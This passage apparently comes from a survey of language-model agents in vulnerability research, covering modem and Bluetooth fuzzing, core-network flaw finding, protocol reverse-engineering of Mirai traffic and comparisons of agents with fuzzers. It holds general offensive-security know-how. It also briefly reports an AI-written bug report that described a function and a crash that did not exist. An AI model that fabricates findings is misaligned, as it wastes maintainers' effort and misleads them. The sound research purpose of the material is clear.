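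Hua and colleagues call a crash novel if its identifier does not appear in any public source, and they count every occurrence. Their term does not refer to the last row. They found public identifiers only for the Dimensity 900, so every crash with an identifier on the other four phones was novel by definition. The 141 novel crashes they report for the best sessions therefore largely reflect how little anyone has published about these phones.

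A vendor often knows about a flaw before the public does. MediaTek's *September 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026), for example, states that phone makers learned of the flaws and the patches at least two months before publication. Two of the phones also had old security patches, the Dimensity 900 phone from May 2023 and the UNISOC phone from December 2020, so both were probably missing fixes for flaws that the vendors had known about for years.

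The two new vulnerabilities are the best evidence that 5uGue can make real discoveries. MediaTek rated both as high-severity, and one has a CVE. 5uGue found them in separate sessions on the Dimensity 6300 phone, which had an August 2025 patch. 5Ghoul had found nothing on that phone in five attempts. The researchers report denial of service as the effect of their findings, not control of the phone or access to its data.

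The other 44 are harder to classify. At most ten of the 46 unique crashes can match the published identifiers for the Dimensity 900, so at least 34 of the 44 were not on that list. The agent may have found many of them independently, which would show that it can discover flaws, even though the vendors already knew about these. But an identifier can include a firmware line number, which may change between versions, so some of the 34 could be published flaws with a different identifier on another phone.

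### Testing without most of the published work

To test how much 5uGue depends on outside information, Hua and colleagues removed its collection of papers and blocked the code-hosting sites GitHub and GitLab, as well as the website where 5Ghoul's creators describe their findings. The agent could still search the rest of the web. With its original strategy, it caused a crash in only one of five sessions.

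In the successful session, unlike the others, the agent had tried many possibilities within one test instead of testing them separately. The researchers then rewrote the instructions so that the agent would start with this kind of broad search and keep a systematic record of what it had tried. They ran the new version five times on each of two phones.

| Phone | Version | All crashes | Unique crashes |
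|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensity 900 | Full access, original instructions | 32.2 | 10.0 |
| Dimensity 900 | Restricted access, new instructions | 17.4 | 2.8 |
| UNISOC UD710 | Full access, original instructions | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| UNISOC UD710 | Restricted access, new instructions | 22.2 | 3.4 |

On the Dimensity 900 phone, the restricted agent found less than a third as many unique crashes as the original agent with full access, and two of its five sessions found none. On the UNISOC phone, it did better than the original agent. This is plausible because little had been published about UNISOC modems, so the restriction took little away, and the new instructions made the search more thorough. The researchers did not test the new instructions with full access, which would have separated the two effects.

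Hua and colleagues conclude that the agent can find its own starting points when outside knowledge is limited. The experiment supports this only with the qualification that people had to supply a new strategy. 5uGue's forced reviews are supposed to make the model change course when its tests fail, but they did not rescue four of the five original sessions. The new instructions run to nearly two pages and include lessons from earlier sessions, such as staying close to areas that have already produced crashes. Changing the instructions required no new code, but someone had to work out why the old strategy had failed. A stricter test would use the new instructions on phones that the researchers had not used while developing them.

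The restrictions also could not remove what Sonnet had learned in training. About 30% of the crashes in the restricted sessions on the Dimensity 900 phone had published identifiers. The agent may have found these by searching, but it may also have remembered relevant details or read about them on an unblocked site.

The speed of the first crash also suggests that published work matters. With full access, the agent usually crashed the four MediaTek phones within three tests, even those for which the researchers had found no public identifiers. On the UNISOC phone, it needed 3, 3, 23, 25 and 40 tests. A likely explanation is that MediaTek's modems share enough code that a flaw published for one is a good lead on another.

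5uGue is thus strongest at turning published research into working tests for a particular phone, then trying similar tests to find more crashes. This helps check whether a phone is still exposed to known flaws without needing an expert to read the research and adapt the tests. The evidence that it can discover flaws on its own is much more limited, consisting mainly of two new vulnerabilities, an unknown number of independent rediscoveries, and the results on the UNISOC phone.

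### The same agent on Bluetooth

The researchers also adapted 5uGue to Bluetooth Classic, which wireless headphones commonly use. They connected the agent to an existing Bluetooth testing tool and changed the instructions, but kept the main loop. They tested a development board with a widely used Bluetooth chip.

In five sessions, the agent caused an average of 8 crashes per session, 1.6 of them unique. One session caused 18 crashes, another caused one and another none. The researchers could not reproduce three of the eight unique crashes. This is a known problem in wireless testing, where a crash may depend on timing or earlier messages, but a developer can do little with a crash that cannot be reproduced. The researchers did not run a conventional Bluetooth fuzzer for comparison, so the experiment shows that the loop can work with another protocol, but not that it works better there than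 existing tools.

### Agents that look for known mistakes in core networks

Published flaws can also help researchers find new ones if programmers have made the same mistake elsewhere. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery*, used this idea to test the core network, the central part of a mobile operator's system that manages connections and forwards traffic. Their system, iFinder, came out in July 2026. It starts by reading source code and runs a test only when it suspects a particular flaw, so it is not a fuzzer.

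The researchers began with 22 reported flaws in two open-source core networks. Many arose because one part of the network trusted messages from another without checking them. iFinder turned the flaws into six general patterns, which an expert reviewed. One agent searches a program's code for these patterns using text-search tools. A second consults the mobile-network standards to find the earlier steps in the message exchange, then checks whether the code for those steps already prevents the problem. A third writes a test, runs it on a simulated network and revises it up to five times if it fails.

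iFinder found 84 previously unknown flaws in seven open-source core networks. Developers confirmed 83 of them and had fixed 58 by the time of the paper, and 81 have CVEs. These numbers are not directly comparable with 5uGue's two new vulnerabilities, because iFinder could read the source code of everything it tested, and other researchers had paid less attention to the internal messages of core networks than to phone modems. Still, iFinder's results show that an agent that starts from known flaws can find new ones if it looks for the same underlying mistakes in code that others have not checked for them.

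iFinder also had trouble with the difference between a crash and a vulnerability. In a trial on the 22 known flaws, Lin and colleagues found that the second agent reduced the number of false alarms from 62 to 19, and that running the tests reduced it only to 12. In the remaining cases, the test had crashed the program through a different flaw from the one that iFinder was trying to confirm. The third agent accepted any crash as confirmation, so the researchers had to compare the location of each crash with the suspected flaw by hand.

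## SemPRE: working out undocumented message formats

ChatAFL and its successors work best on protocols with public specifications, which the model either learned in training or can read. Many protocols have no public specification. Makers of factory equipment and household devices often keep their formats private, and malware writers have good reason to do the same. Anyone who wants to test such a protocol, or recognize its traffic, must first reverse-engineer it from recorded messages or from a program that reads them.

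### Finding the fields and saying what they mean

A message in an unknown binary protocol is a row of numbers between 0 and 255, one for each byte. The analyst has to find where each field begins and ends, then work out its purpose. The table shows the fields and their purposes for a 12-byte request in Modbus, a public protocol for industrial equipment. The request asks a device to report some of its stored values.

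| Length | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | Transaction number | Lets the sender match the reply to the request |
| 2 bytes | Protocol number | Always zero |
| 2 bytes | Length | How many bytes follow (six) |
| 1 byte | Unit number | Which device the request is for |
| 1 byte | Function code | What the device should do |
| 2 bytes | Starting address | Where to begin reading |
| 2 bytes | Quantity | How many values to read |

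A 12-byte message has 11 gaps between its bytes, and each gap may or may not be a boundary, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to divide the message, only one of which matches the table.

The SemPRE system uses a language model for both tasks. In *SEMPRE*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) score the system's description of each field on two labels, type and function. The type is the kind of data, chosen from five options such as integer or text string. The function is the field's purpose, chosen from six options such as command, length or checksum. In the Modbus request, the length field's type is integer and its function is length. The function code's type is a fixed set of values and its function is command.

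These labels are much coarser than the meanings in the table. No function label fits the starting address or the quantity, so even if every label were correct, an analyst could not tell from them which field is which. In the 50 Modbus messages that Xu and colleagues used, all 378 fields have a type label but only 100 have a function label.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of a tool's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct answers that the tool found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

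Suppose a tool finds all six boundaries inside the Modbus request but also cuts each of the last two fields in half. It reports eight boundaries, six of them real, so its precision is 0.75, its recall is 1.00 and its F1 is 0.86. Counting whole fields gives a lower score, because only five of the nine fields it reports match the message's seven actual fields. Precision is then 0.56, recall 0.71 and F1 0.63.

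The published scores appear to count field boundaries, although Xu and colleagues state that they count whole fields. The researchers themselves criticize an earlier tool's developers for counting boundaries, because this makes wrong answers look better. On DNS, SemPRE has a recall of 1.00 but a precision of 0.56. If it had recovered every field whole, no bytes would be left over for false fields, so its precision would also be 1.00. The comparison between tools is still fair, since the researchers scored them all the same way, but SemPRE probably recovers fewer whole fields than an F1 of 0.76 suggests.

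### Recorded traffic and running programs

One family of tools works only from recorded traffic. A third byte that is zero in every message is probably part of a fixed field, and a number that rises by one with each message is probably a counter. These tools need no access to the program, but the recordings have to be varied. A field that has the same value in every recording looks fixed even if it is not, and a message type that nobody recorded is missing from the inferred format. *DynPRE*, by Luo, Liang and colleagues, reduces this dependence on the recordings by sending its own messages to a server and learning from the replies.

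The other family works by running a program that implements the protocol and observing how it handles a message. The usual technique, dynamic taint analysis, marks each incoming byte and tracks which of the program's instructions use it. If the program always loads two bytes together, treats them as one number and uses it to determine how much more to read, they are almost certainly a length field. Loops are informative too, because a program often reads a list or a piece of text by repeating the same instructions.

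This evidence is better, and one message may be enough to get it. But it shows only how the program handles the messages it receives, so this approach also depends on the available examples. *Breaking the Traffic Barrier* (2025), which introduces a tool that probes the program by itself, criticises both families for this dependence. It adds that existing tools do too little to account for protocols with several message formats.

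Interpreting the evidence is also difficult. The strongest earlier tool in the SemPRE comparison, described in *BinPRE* (2024), labels fields using rules written by experts. Xu and colleagues show how these rules fail. BinPRE missed a file name containing a slash because its rule for file names does not allow one. In another message, it mistook a two-byte length for two one-byte lengths.

### How SemPRE combines the two kinds of evidence

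SemPRE replaces the expert rules with a language model but still uses evidence from the running program. While the program processes one message, ordinary code records which bytes the program uses together and where it loops. The model then divides the message into fields from left to right. At each step it proposes up to five places where the next field might end, and scores them by how well they fit the recorded evidence and the usual patterns of protocols. SemPRE keeps the most consistent division of the whole message.

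Some messages contain a second message in a different protocol. If the model classifies part of a message as an embedded message, SemPRE divides that part separately.

Next, the model labels the fields, considering neighboring fields together. A length field, for example, should match the size of the data after it. The model marks its high-confidence labels, and SemPRE holds these fixed while it reconsiders the uncertain boundaries. It then revises the labels and repeats the process until nothing improves or it reaches a limit and starts over.

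In a test on ten messages from each of eight protocols, looking for nested messages raised the average F1 for boundaries from 0.58 to 0.76. Repeatedly revising boundaries and labels in turn, which is the paper's central idea, left that average at 0.76 but raised the score for type labels from 0.56 to 0.62 and for function labels from 0.58 to 0.74.

Xu and colleagues also report testing two other protocols with nested messages. The scores for these protocols exactly match those for DNP3 and DNS in a different test. This looks like a copying error, so the scores are not useful evidence.

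### Results on eight well-known protocols

The main experiment used 360 messages from eight protocols, four industrial and four used on ordinary networks, including DNS and HTTP. The researchers took the correct answers mainly from the protocols' documentation and checked them against Wireshark, a program that decodes network traffic. SemPRE used o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, except where the table lists another model. The scores are average F1.

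| System | Boundaries | Types | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemPRE | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| BinPRE | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| o3 alone | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| SemPRE, told to ignore prior knowledge | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| o3 alone, told to ignore prior knowledge | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| SemPRE with DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| SemPRE with Hy3 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

SemPRE's lead over BinPRE is large, but it varies by protocol. On Modbus, the simplest format, BinPRE scored 1.00 for boundaries and SemPRE scored 0.99. On S7comm, a proprietary protocol for Siemens industrial controllers, BinPRE scored 0.05 and SemPRE scored 0.81. The averages give more weight to protocols with more fields, and two of the eight protocols supplied 62% of the fields. If each protocol counts equally, SemPRE averages 0.80 for boundaries and BinPRE averages 0.47.

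BinPRE's score of 0.14 for types is partly due to how types were scored. A tool gets no credit for a field's type if it gets the field's boundary wrong, so BinPRE's boundary errors count against it twice. BinPRE also sometimes gives a field several possible types, which Xu and colleagues count as wrong even if one is right, because they regard it as guessing. It scored zero for types on four of the eight protocols.

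The comparison with o3 alone is more informative about the method. For types, o3 alone scored 0.58, which accounts for most of the difference between 0.14 and 0.72, and it did better than SemPRE on four protocols. For boundaries, o3 alone scored 0.53, and the evidence from the running program and the structured search together added 0.23.

The paper reports inconsistent results for o3 by itself. In a pilot study described in the introduction, o3 scored below 0.50 for boundaries on S7comm, FTP and DNS. In a later table it scored 0.80, 0.48 and 0.70, with the same number of messages from each protocol. Xu and colleagues do not explain the change. This matters because they use the pilot to argue that a model cannot do the task without more structure, but o3's later S7comm score is almost equal to SemPRE's.

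The choice of model also matters more than the paper suggests. SemPRE's score for boundaries fell from 0.76 to 0.58 with DeepSeek V3.1 and to 0.49 with Hy3, although the paper describes the results with other models as comparable. Both scores are still better than BinPRE's, but the DeepSeek version is only slightly ahead of o3 alone. Stronger models than any of these are now available and might raise all the scores.

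SemPRE was also limited by how much input o3 could accept. The program that handles DNP3, a protocol used by electricity and water companies, checks nearly every byte it receives, so the record of its behavior was very long and SemPRE could give o3 less than 10% of it. An older tool that could use the whole record scored 0.91 for boundaries on DNP3, compared with 0.80 for SemPRE. Models that accept longer inputs should reduce this problem.

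### How much the model already knew

All eight protocols appear in many manuals and programs, so o3's training data almost certainly included them. A model that recognizes a DNS message can recall the format instead of working it out, but it could not do this with an undocumented protocol.

Xu and colleagues tried to measure this by telling the model not to use its knowledge of the eight protocols. SemPRE's F1 for boundaries fell only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.72, but its F1 for types fell from 0.72 to 0.45, which was no better than o3 alone under the same instruction.

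The average of 0.45 is uncertain because it does not match the scores for individual protocols in the same table, which average about 0.58 when weighted by number of fields. The EtherNet/IP scores in that table also differ from those elsewhere in the paper, so they may be wrong and the 0.45 may be right.

A more basic problem is that an instruction does not remove knowledge. The model may still recognize the protocol and answer accordingly, or it may leave out details it could have worked out from the message. Some scores rose under the instruction, which a real loss of knowledge would be unlikely to cause. SemPRE's score for boundaries on HTTP rose from 0.60 to 0.85, and that of o3 alone on DNS from 0.70 to 0.87. Xu and colleagues take the lower average scores of o3 alone as proof that the instruction worked, but a model that was only answering more cautiously would also score lower.

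Even a perfect version of this test would address a slightly different question. Designers of private protocols reuse common patterns, such as putting a length before the data it describes. It is fair for a model to use general knowledge of such patterns, as an analyst might when facing an unknown protocol, but knowledge of the particular protocol would make the test unfair.

Testing on obscure protocols is a better way to exclude that knowledge. Xu and colleagues used three from GitHub, called KTP, CCN and Xfer.

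| System | Boundaries | Types | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemPRE | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| o3 alone | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| BinPRE | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The three protocols supplied only 26 messages, with 208 fields, 57 of which have a function label. A few messages of the same kind could therefore change the averages considerably. SemPRE got every boundary right in CCN but scored 0.50 on KTP, where o3 alone scored 0.57. The programs are public, so o3 may have seen their source code even though no specification exists.

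Still, the scores for boundaries and types are close to those in the first test, and there is a plausible reason for the pattern. A program has to read a field as a unit even if it is undocumented, so the program's behavior reveals the boundaries. That behavior reveals less about the type of data in the field, so the model has to infer the rest from its knowledge of other protocols. For a truly unknown protocol, scores of about 0.7 for boundaries and 0.4 to 0.5 for types are a better expectation than the figures in the abstract.

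### Whether the process settles on the right answer

The proof in the body of the paper shows only that the revision process reaches a point where it stops changing, and only under two assumptions. This replaces stronger claims made earlier in the paper. According to the abstract, each round of revision improves the result until the process converges, and according to the introduction, the researchers proved that it converges to a local optimum, an answer that no small change would improve.

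A message of fixed length can be divided in a finite number of ways, 2,048 for the Modbus request, and each division can be labelled in a finite number of ways. If every accepted revision keeps or raises a consistency score, and the set of fixed labels only grows, the process must eventually run out of changes to make.

The assumptions are that the labels the model is confident about are reliable, and that an accepted revision never makes the answer less consistent. Neither always holds, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because the same model both makes the guesses and decides which to trust. If it confidently labels an ordinary number as a length, SemPRE will keep that label and fit the later boundaries around it. The result may be stable and consistent but wrong, and an analyst with no specification has no easy way to notice the error.

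### The need for a program to watch

SemPRE needs a copy of a program that reads the protocol and must be able to observe it closely as it runs. Recorded traffic alone is not enough. An analyst can often meet this condition for a computer application or a malware sample. It is harder to meet for a phone's modem or a household device whose maker does not publish the firmware, which is why mGPTFuzz and 5uGue tested their targets from outside. It is impossible to meet for a server that someone else operates, unless the client program is available and reveals enough about the protocol.

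Xu and colleagues tested SemPRE on compiled programs for eight well-known protocols and three obscure ones, all from open-source projects. They did not test it on harder cases such as commercial programs, which may be larger and are sometimes designed to resist observation. SemPRE also treats the byte as the smallest unit, so it cannot separate fields that share a byte. This is a serious limit for the networks inside cars, where single bits often report a fault or switch something on.

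### Mirai and the analysis of malware

The clearest defensive use is analyzing malware. The Mirai family, for example, takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers and joins them into a botnet controlled by a command server. Defenders who understand the botnet's protocol can recognize an infected device's traffic and tell which commands the server has sent it.

Xu and colleagues tested SemPRE on a compiled variant of Mirai and ten messages between the server and an infected device. SemPRE scored 0.83 for boundaries, 0.69 for types and 0.74 for functions, and got every boundary right in nine of the ten messages. BinPRE scored almost zero for boundaries because it is designed for programs that read each message once, and Mirai reads the same message twice. When the researchers added information about the second reading, BinPRE scored 0.55 and got two of the ten messages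 entirely right. SemPRE, which uses a language model, scored the same with or without this information. A rule-based tool can thus fail on a program that behaves in a way its designers did not foresee.

The Mirai result is weaker evidence of how SemPRE would perform on unfamiliar malware. The researchers used Mirai's public source code to establish the correct answers, and o3 had very likely seen that code or read descriptions of it. For Mirai, they did not repeat the instruction to ignore prior knowledge. Malware authors can also disguise how their programs handle data, a problem Xu and colleagues leave to future research.

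*LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (2026), a second study of Mirai, tried to separate a model's reasoning from its memory. The paper addresses a common problem for analysts, that malware may do little without orders and its command server may no longer exist. A model reads the malware's decompiled code, an approximate reconstruction of the source, and describes how the malware communicates. The system then builds a substitute server from the description so that analysts can observe how the malware behaves.

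The model correctly extracted all 20 protocol elements that the researchers checked, and the substitute server fully reproduced seven of the malware's ten types of attack. The method also worked on a version of Mirai that the researchers had modified, and they conclude from this that the model did not depend on what it had learned in training. The test shows that the model was not simply repeating the original, but the modified version was still based on public code, so a new family of malware would be a stronger test.

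### Two studies of malware and industrial protocols

*Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 48 peer-reviewed studies, two of which deal with undocumented message formats. It describes how those two work but gives no scores for them, so it does not show whether they do better or worse than SemPRE.

The first is MALPRE, which Yuyao Huang and three co-authors presented in 2025. It uses the open model Qwen2.5-72B to work out the protocols that malware uses. Ordinary tools select the parts of the program relevant to its messages, and agents analyze those parts and describe the protocol in words. Like SemPRE, MALPRE needs the program. The researchers checked their results against known correct answers and released their code.

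The second study, which Yahui Yang and three co-authors published in 2026, concerns the proprietary protocols of industrial control systems. It is the only one of the 48 studies whose main input is the raw bytes of messages. Because SemPRE has no program to analyse, it looks up knowledge about protocols from several sources and gives it to the model, DeepSeek-R1. The researchers assessed the results using reference answers and expert judgment, but did not release their code.

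Comparison would be difficult even with scores. Hu and colleagues found that only 19 of the 48 studies used a standard benchmark. They also warn that analysts often write the instructions, choose the examples or check the answers without reporting how much they contributed, so it can be unclear how much of a result is due to the model.

### From an inferred format to a fuzzer

Xu and colleagues list finding vulnerabilities as one purpose of their work, but they did not connect SemPRE to a fuzzer. Its output would need further work before a fuzzer could use it. A fuzzer needs one grammar for all messages of a type, whereas SemPRE analyzes each message separately. It deliberately does not reconcile the results because, without correct answers to check against, a mistake in analyzing one message could spread to the others. For most servers, a fuzzer also needs a state machine, which SemPRE does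 not try to infer.

For public protocols, researchers have both inferred protocol details and used them in fuzzing. APFuzz did this with message fields and ProtocolGPT with state machines. Of the two, only ProtocolGPT's results show a clear benefit from the inferred information, and it needs source code, which is rarely available for proprietary programs.

No published work appears to measure what a format inferred by a language model adds to the fuzzing of undocumented protocols. The industrial study is the most likely to have measured this. The survey by Hu and colleagues lists the fuzzer BooFuzz among the software used in the study, which suggests that the study's researchers sent test messages based on the inferred formats, but the survey doesn't report coverage or flaws.

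The accuracy a fuzzer would need is also unknown. A wrong field boundary may only waste some tests, but if the tool misses a checksum, the server may reject every altered message. An F1 score counts the two mistakes equally, so a rise from 0.39 to 0.76 could make a large difference to a fuzzer or almost none, depending on which fields the tool gets right.

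## Agents that read source code, compared with fuzzers

iFinder found flaws in core networks mainly by reading source code. If a model can do that, using it to supply seeds and grammars to a fuzzer may waste much of its ability. The best evidence on this question comes from a web browser, not a network protocol. For network software, there are mostly individual discoveries and few side-by-side comparisons.

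### Big Sleep and Fuzzilli on a JavaScript engine

Google uses two automated tools to look for flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines. Big Sleep is an agent that reviews new code daily and writes a test for each flaw it suspects. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares what the two tools found between April and September 2026.

Big Sleep and Fuzzilli can be compared fairly directly, because both examine newly added code and report through the same system. Fuzzilli is also hard to outperform, because it is designed for a specific kind of target. In 2024, Big Sleep found a flaw in the SQLite database that Google's researchers then failed to find with 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing, SecurityWeek reported. But according to Project Zero's *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, the agent's developers thought that a target-specific fuzzer would probably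 be at least as effective as the agent.

| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, excluding duplicates | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep filed more reports than Fuzzilli, partly because it found many configuration errors, which are real but rarely affect security. Fuzzilli reported more vulnerabilities, but many of its reports were duplicates, which the reporting system can miss when one flaw causes slightly different crashes. Big Sleep leads again in the last row, which includes 47% of its reported vulnerabilities and only 21% of Fuzzilli's.

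Groß calls the final result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep. There is no comparison of cost per flaw, because Google has done some work to make its fuzzing system efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep.

### Why the overlap could be 25% or 60%

The vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep and Fuzzilli overlapped by only 25%. If this is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities, the tools found about 66 in total, of which both found 16, Big Sleep alone found 29 and Fuzzilli alone found 21.

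Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that Fuzzilli usually starts testing new code within a few hours, so developers may fix a flaw it reports before Big Sleep analyzes the faulty code.

Project Zero, the Google security team that made the comparison, therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. These put the theoretical overlap, an estimate of what both tools could have found, at about 60%. The lower figure describes only what both tools reported. Experiments on past flaws can overestimate the overlap, because a model's training data may include descriptions of some of those flaws.

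Even at 60% overlap, two in five vulnerabilities could be found by only one tool. Groß therefore recommends that software makers use both.

### What each approach misses

A fuzzer that watches for crashes will usually miss configuration errors like those in Big Sleep's early reports, because the program keeps running. Such a fuzzer can also miss flaws that cause a detectable failure. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a controlled experiment on such flaws in Java programs rather than network protocols. Team Atlanta won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA for systems that find and repair flaws automatically.

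The team assembled 54 vulnerabilities from 22 projects. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, triggered eight of them with 3 processor cores and 12 hours per target, and still only eight with 50 cores and 24 hours. For half of the targets, it reached 95% of its final code coverage within 15 minutes. It never reached the vulnerable code for 46% of the flaws. For another 39%, it reached the code but could not produce the input needed to trigger the flaw, such as a correctly structured archive file.

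Team Atlanta's system, Gondar, combines Jazzer with agents that read a program's code and write inputs for it. Its best version triggered 41 of the 54 flaws. Seven flaws needed both the agents and the fuzzer. In one case, an agent wrote an archive file that was almost right, and the fuzzer's random changes turned it into one that triggered the flaw. An agent can work out what input a program expects, and the fuzzer can then try millions of small variations on it much faster than the agent could.

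Gondar's lead may not be as large on other software. Team Atlanta built the benchmark, and 20 of the 54 flaws came from the contest for which the team had designed Gondar.

### Old flaws in operating-system network code

Agents have also found flaws in widely used implementations of network protocols. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, a model it initially released only to selected partners.

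The researchers gave each agent a program's source code, a working copy of the program and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model first rated the files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Each agent then started from a different file, which reduced duplicate findings. It read the code for possible flaws and ran the program to check them. Another agent reviewed the reports and filtered out trivial ones.

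The oldest flaw they found, since fixed, had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It was in the code for TCP, the protocol that most internet services use to deliver data reliably, and it let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The crash required two coding errors to combine under a condition that looks impossible and does not arise in normal traffic. Random changes to recorded traffic would be unlikely to create that condition, but a careful reader of the code could work it out.

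The agents also found a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, in its server for the file-sharing protocol NFS. The flaw, which now has a CVE, could let an attacker take complete control of the server without logging in. The mistake was much simpler, a length check that let through too much data. A fuzzer can detect this kind of error, so the flaw may have survived because few people had tested that code thoroughly. Carlini and colleagues similarly conclude that models can check even the files that everyone assumes someone else has checked.

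Earlier testing missed these flaws for years, but their age doesn't show how heavily the code had been fuzzed. FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, is a clearer case because it has been fuzzed heavily. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that had been exploitable for 16 years, although the researchers doubt that an attacker could do much with it.

The OpenBSD search took about 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen findings besides the TCP flaw. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues stress that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

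### A researcher and agents on FreeRDP

*From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes the security company Quarkslab's work on FreeRDP, in which a human researcher had a larger role. FreeRDP is an open-source implementation of the Remote Desktop Protocol, which lets people use one computer from another.

The workflow has five stages. The agents map the code and divide it into pieces, then analyze each piece for possible flaws. Next they sort the suspected flaws and write tests for them. In the last two stages, they determine whether flaws can be combined and what an attacker could do with them.

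The agents do most of the reading and connect related code across files. The researcher directs the investigation, checks every important step and decides which leads deserve more time. Lair argues that the researcher's attention is the scarce resource, so the workflow tests and filters suspected flaws before a person looks at them.

The work uncovered two vulnerabilities in the FreeRDP client that together could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. A person guided the agents throughout, so the result does not show what the agents would have found on their own.

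The part of FreeRDP that interested Quarkslab had no fuzzing harness, the small program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. Someone would have had to write one before fuzzing could begin. Agents can start reading source code without a harness, which gives them a practical advantage on code that has none.

### FuzzingBrain V2: the model proposes and the fuzzer confirms

An agent can also use a fuzzer to check suspected bugs. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software.

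One agent reads the code one function at a time and reports "suspicious points", which are structured descriptions of possible flaws and where they occur in the program's logic. The descriptions avoid line numbers because models often get them wrong. The agent reports anything plausible, and a second agent rejects a point only if it is certain the point is mistaken. A third agent writes small programs that generate test inputs for the remaining points.

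A fuzzer then runs these inputs. If one triggers a memory-error detector, the system has confirmed a flaw. If none does, they become seeds that the fuzzer alters while the model prepares its next attempt. A separate fuzzer explores the program more broadly in the background.

Sheng and colleagues tested the system on 40 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, in 12 projects that included curl, a program for transferring data over networks. It produced 1,277 suspicious points and confirmed 36 of the 40 flaws. The second agent had wrongly rejected one of the 36, but the system still found it because it also makes seeds from rejected points.

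The researchers then removed individual parts. They classed 12 of the 40 flaws as hard, for example because the vulnerable code lay behind a long chain of function calls.

| Version | All flaws found (of 40) | Hard flaws found (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36 | 9 |
| Without the background fuzzer | 35 | 8 |
| Without tools that show what the program did during a test | 28 | 1 |
| Without the fuzzer that checks suspicious points | 19 | 0 |

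Broad fuzzing found only one additional flaw, though it also made the search faster. Testing the model's specific hypotheses and giving it feedback on how far each test had got both helped far more. For one hard flaw, this feedback showed what was blocking the agent, which then got through a three-step encrypted handshake.

Team Atlanta had found 29 of the same flaws when it won the contest, but FuzzingBrain V2 had an advantage because Sheng and colleagues gave it the right fuzzer and error detector for each flaw, whereas the contest teams had to try many combinations. The comparison with Claude Code, a general coding agent, is fairer. Claude Code received the same information as FuzzingBrain V2, along with up to two hours of human guidance per flaw, and found 26 of the flaws.

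FuzzingBrain V2 also assumes that a single input triggers each flaw, so it cannot represent an attack in which one request corrupts the server's state and a later one causes the crash. It also has trouble when the code does not make the stages of a conversation explicit. Both situations make network protocols hard to test, so fuzzers that work with whole conversations, such as AFLNet, remain useful.

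The researchers also ran the system on real projects, but they report inconsistent vulnerability counts. The abstract gives 29 new vulnerabilities, all confirmed and fixed. The results section lists 41, of which developers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23.

### When source code is available

An agent can read source code only when it is available. Fuzzers such as AFLNet also work best with source code, but mGPTFuzz and 5uGue worked without it.

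Agents are becoming less dependent on the original source code. Carlini and colleagues also had Mythos Preview reconstruct approximate source code from compiled programs, then search both versions for flaws. They report that this worked on closed-source browsers and operating systems, and on smartphone firmware. They could publish few details because the flaws had not been fixed, so it is hard to judge how much accuracy the agents lose without the original code.

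Such a model needs a copy of the program, but not necessarily its source code. If a tester cannot get a copy, it is still sensible to use a model to help a fuzzer choose its messages.

### Confirming what an agent finds

A fuzzer normally provides the input that caused a crash, so a developer can rerun the test. An agent can describe a flaw convincingly without having triggered it. One AI-written report about curl, which Stenberg maintains, described a function that did not exist and a crash that did not happen (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*).

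Requiring a reproducible failure removes most such reports. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model. All were real, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the memory-error detector. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a similar experience with radare2, a program-analysis tool that pancake maintains. Radare2 had been fuzzed for years, but Anthropic's scanner still produced 372 reports, each with a test that reproduced the problem, and pancake found no false alarms. But a reproducible bug is not always a security problem. In October 2026, Stenberg considered AI very good at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context.

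Logic errors are harder to confirm than memory errors because they seldom set off an automatic detector. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found such errors in cryptography libraries, including their code for TLS and SSH, but that the researchers could not check these findings as reliably as memory errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to look for logic errors and reports that the simplest methods worked best. For many network protocols, an agent could compare the code with the public standard, which SemFuzz used as its oracle.

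### The cost of an attempt

A single fuzzing test costs almost nothing. Team Atlanta spent $3,264 on 7.2 years of processor time, which is about $1.24 per core per day. At 20 tests a second, a typical speed for a network fuzzer, one core runs about 1.7 million tests a day. An agent run on OpenBSD cost at most $20 on average, which would pay for about 28 million fuzzing tests.

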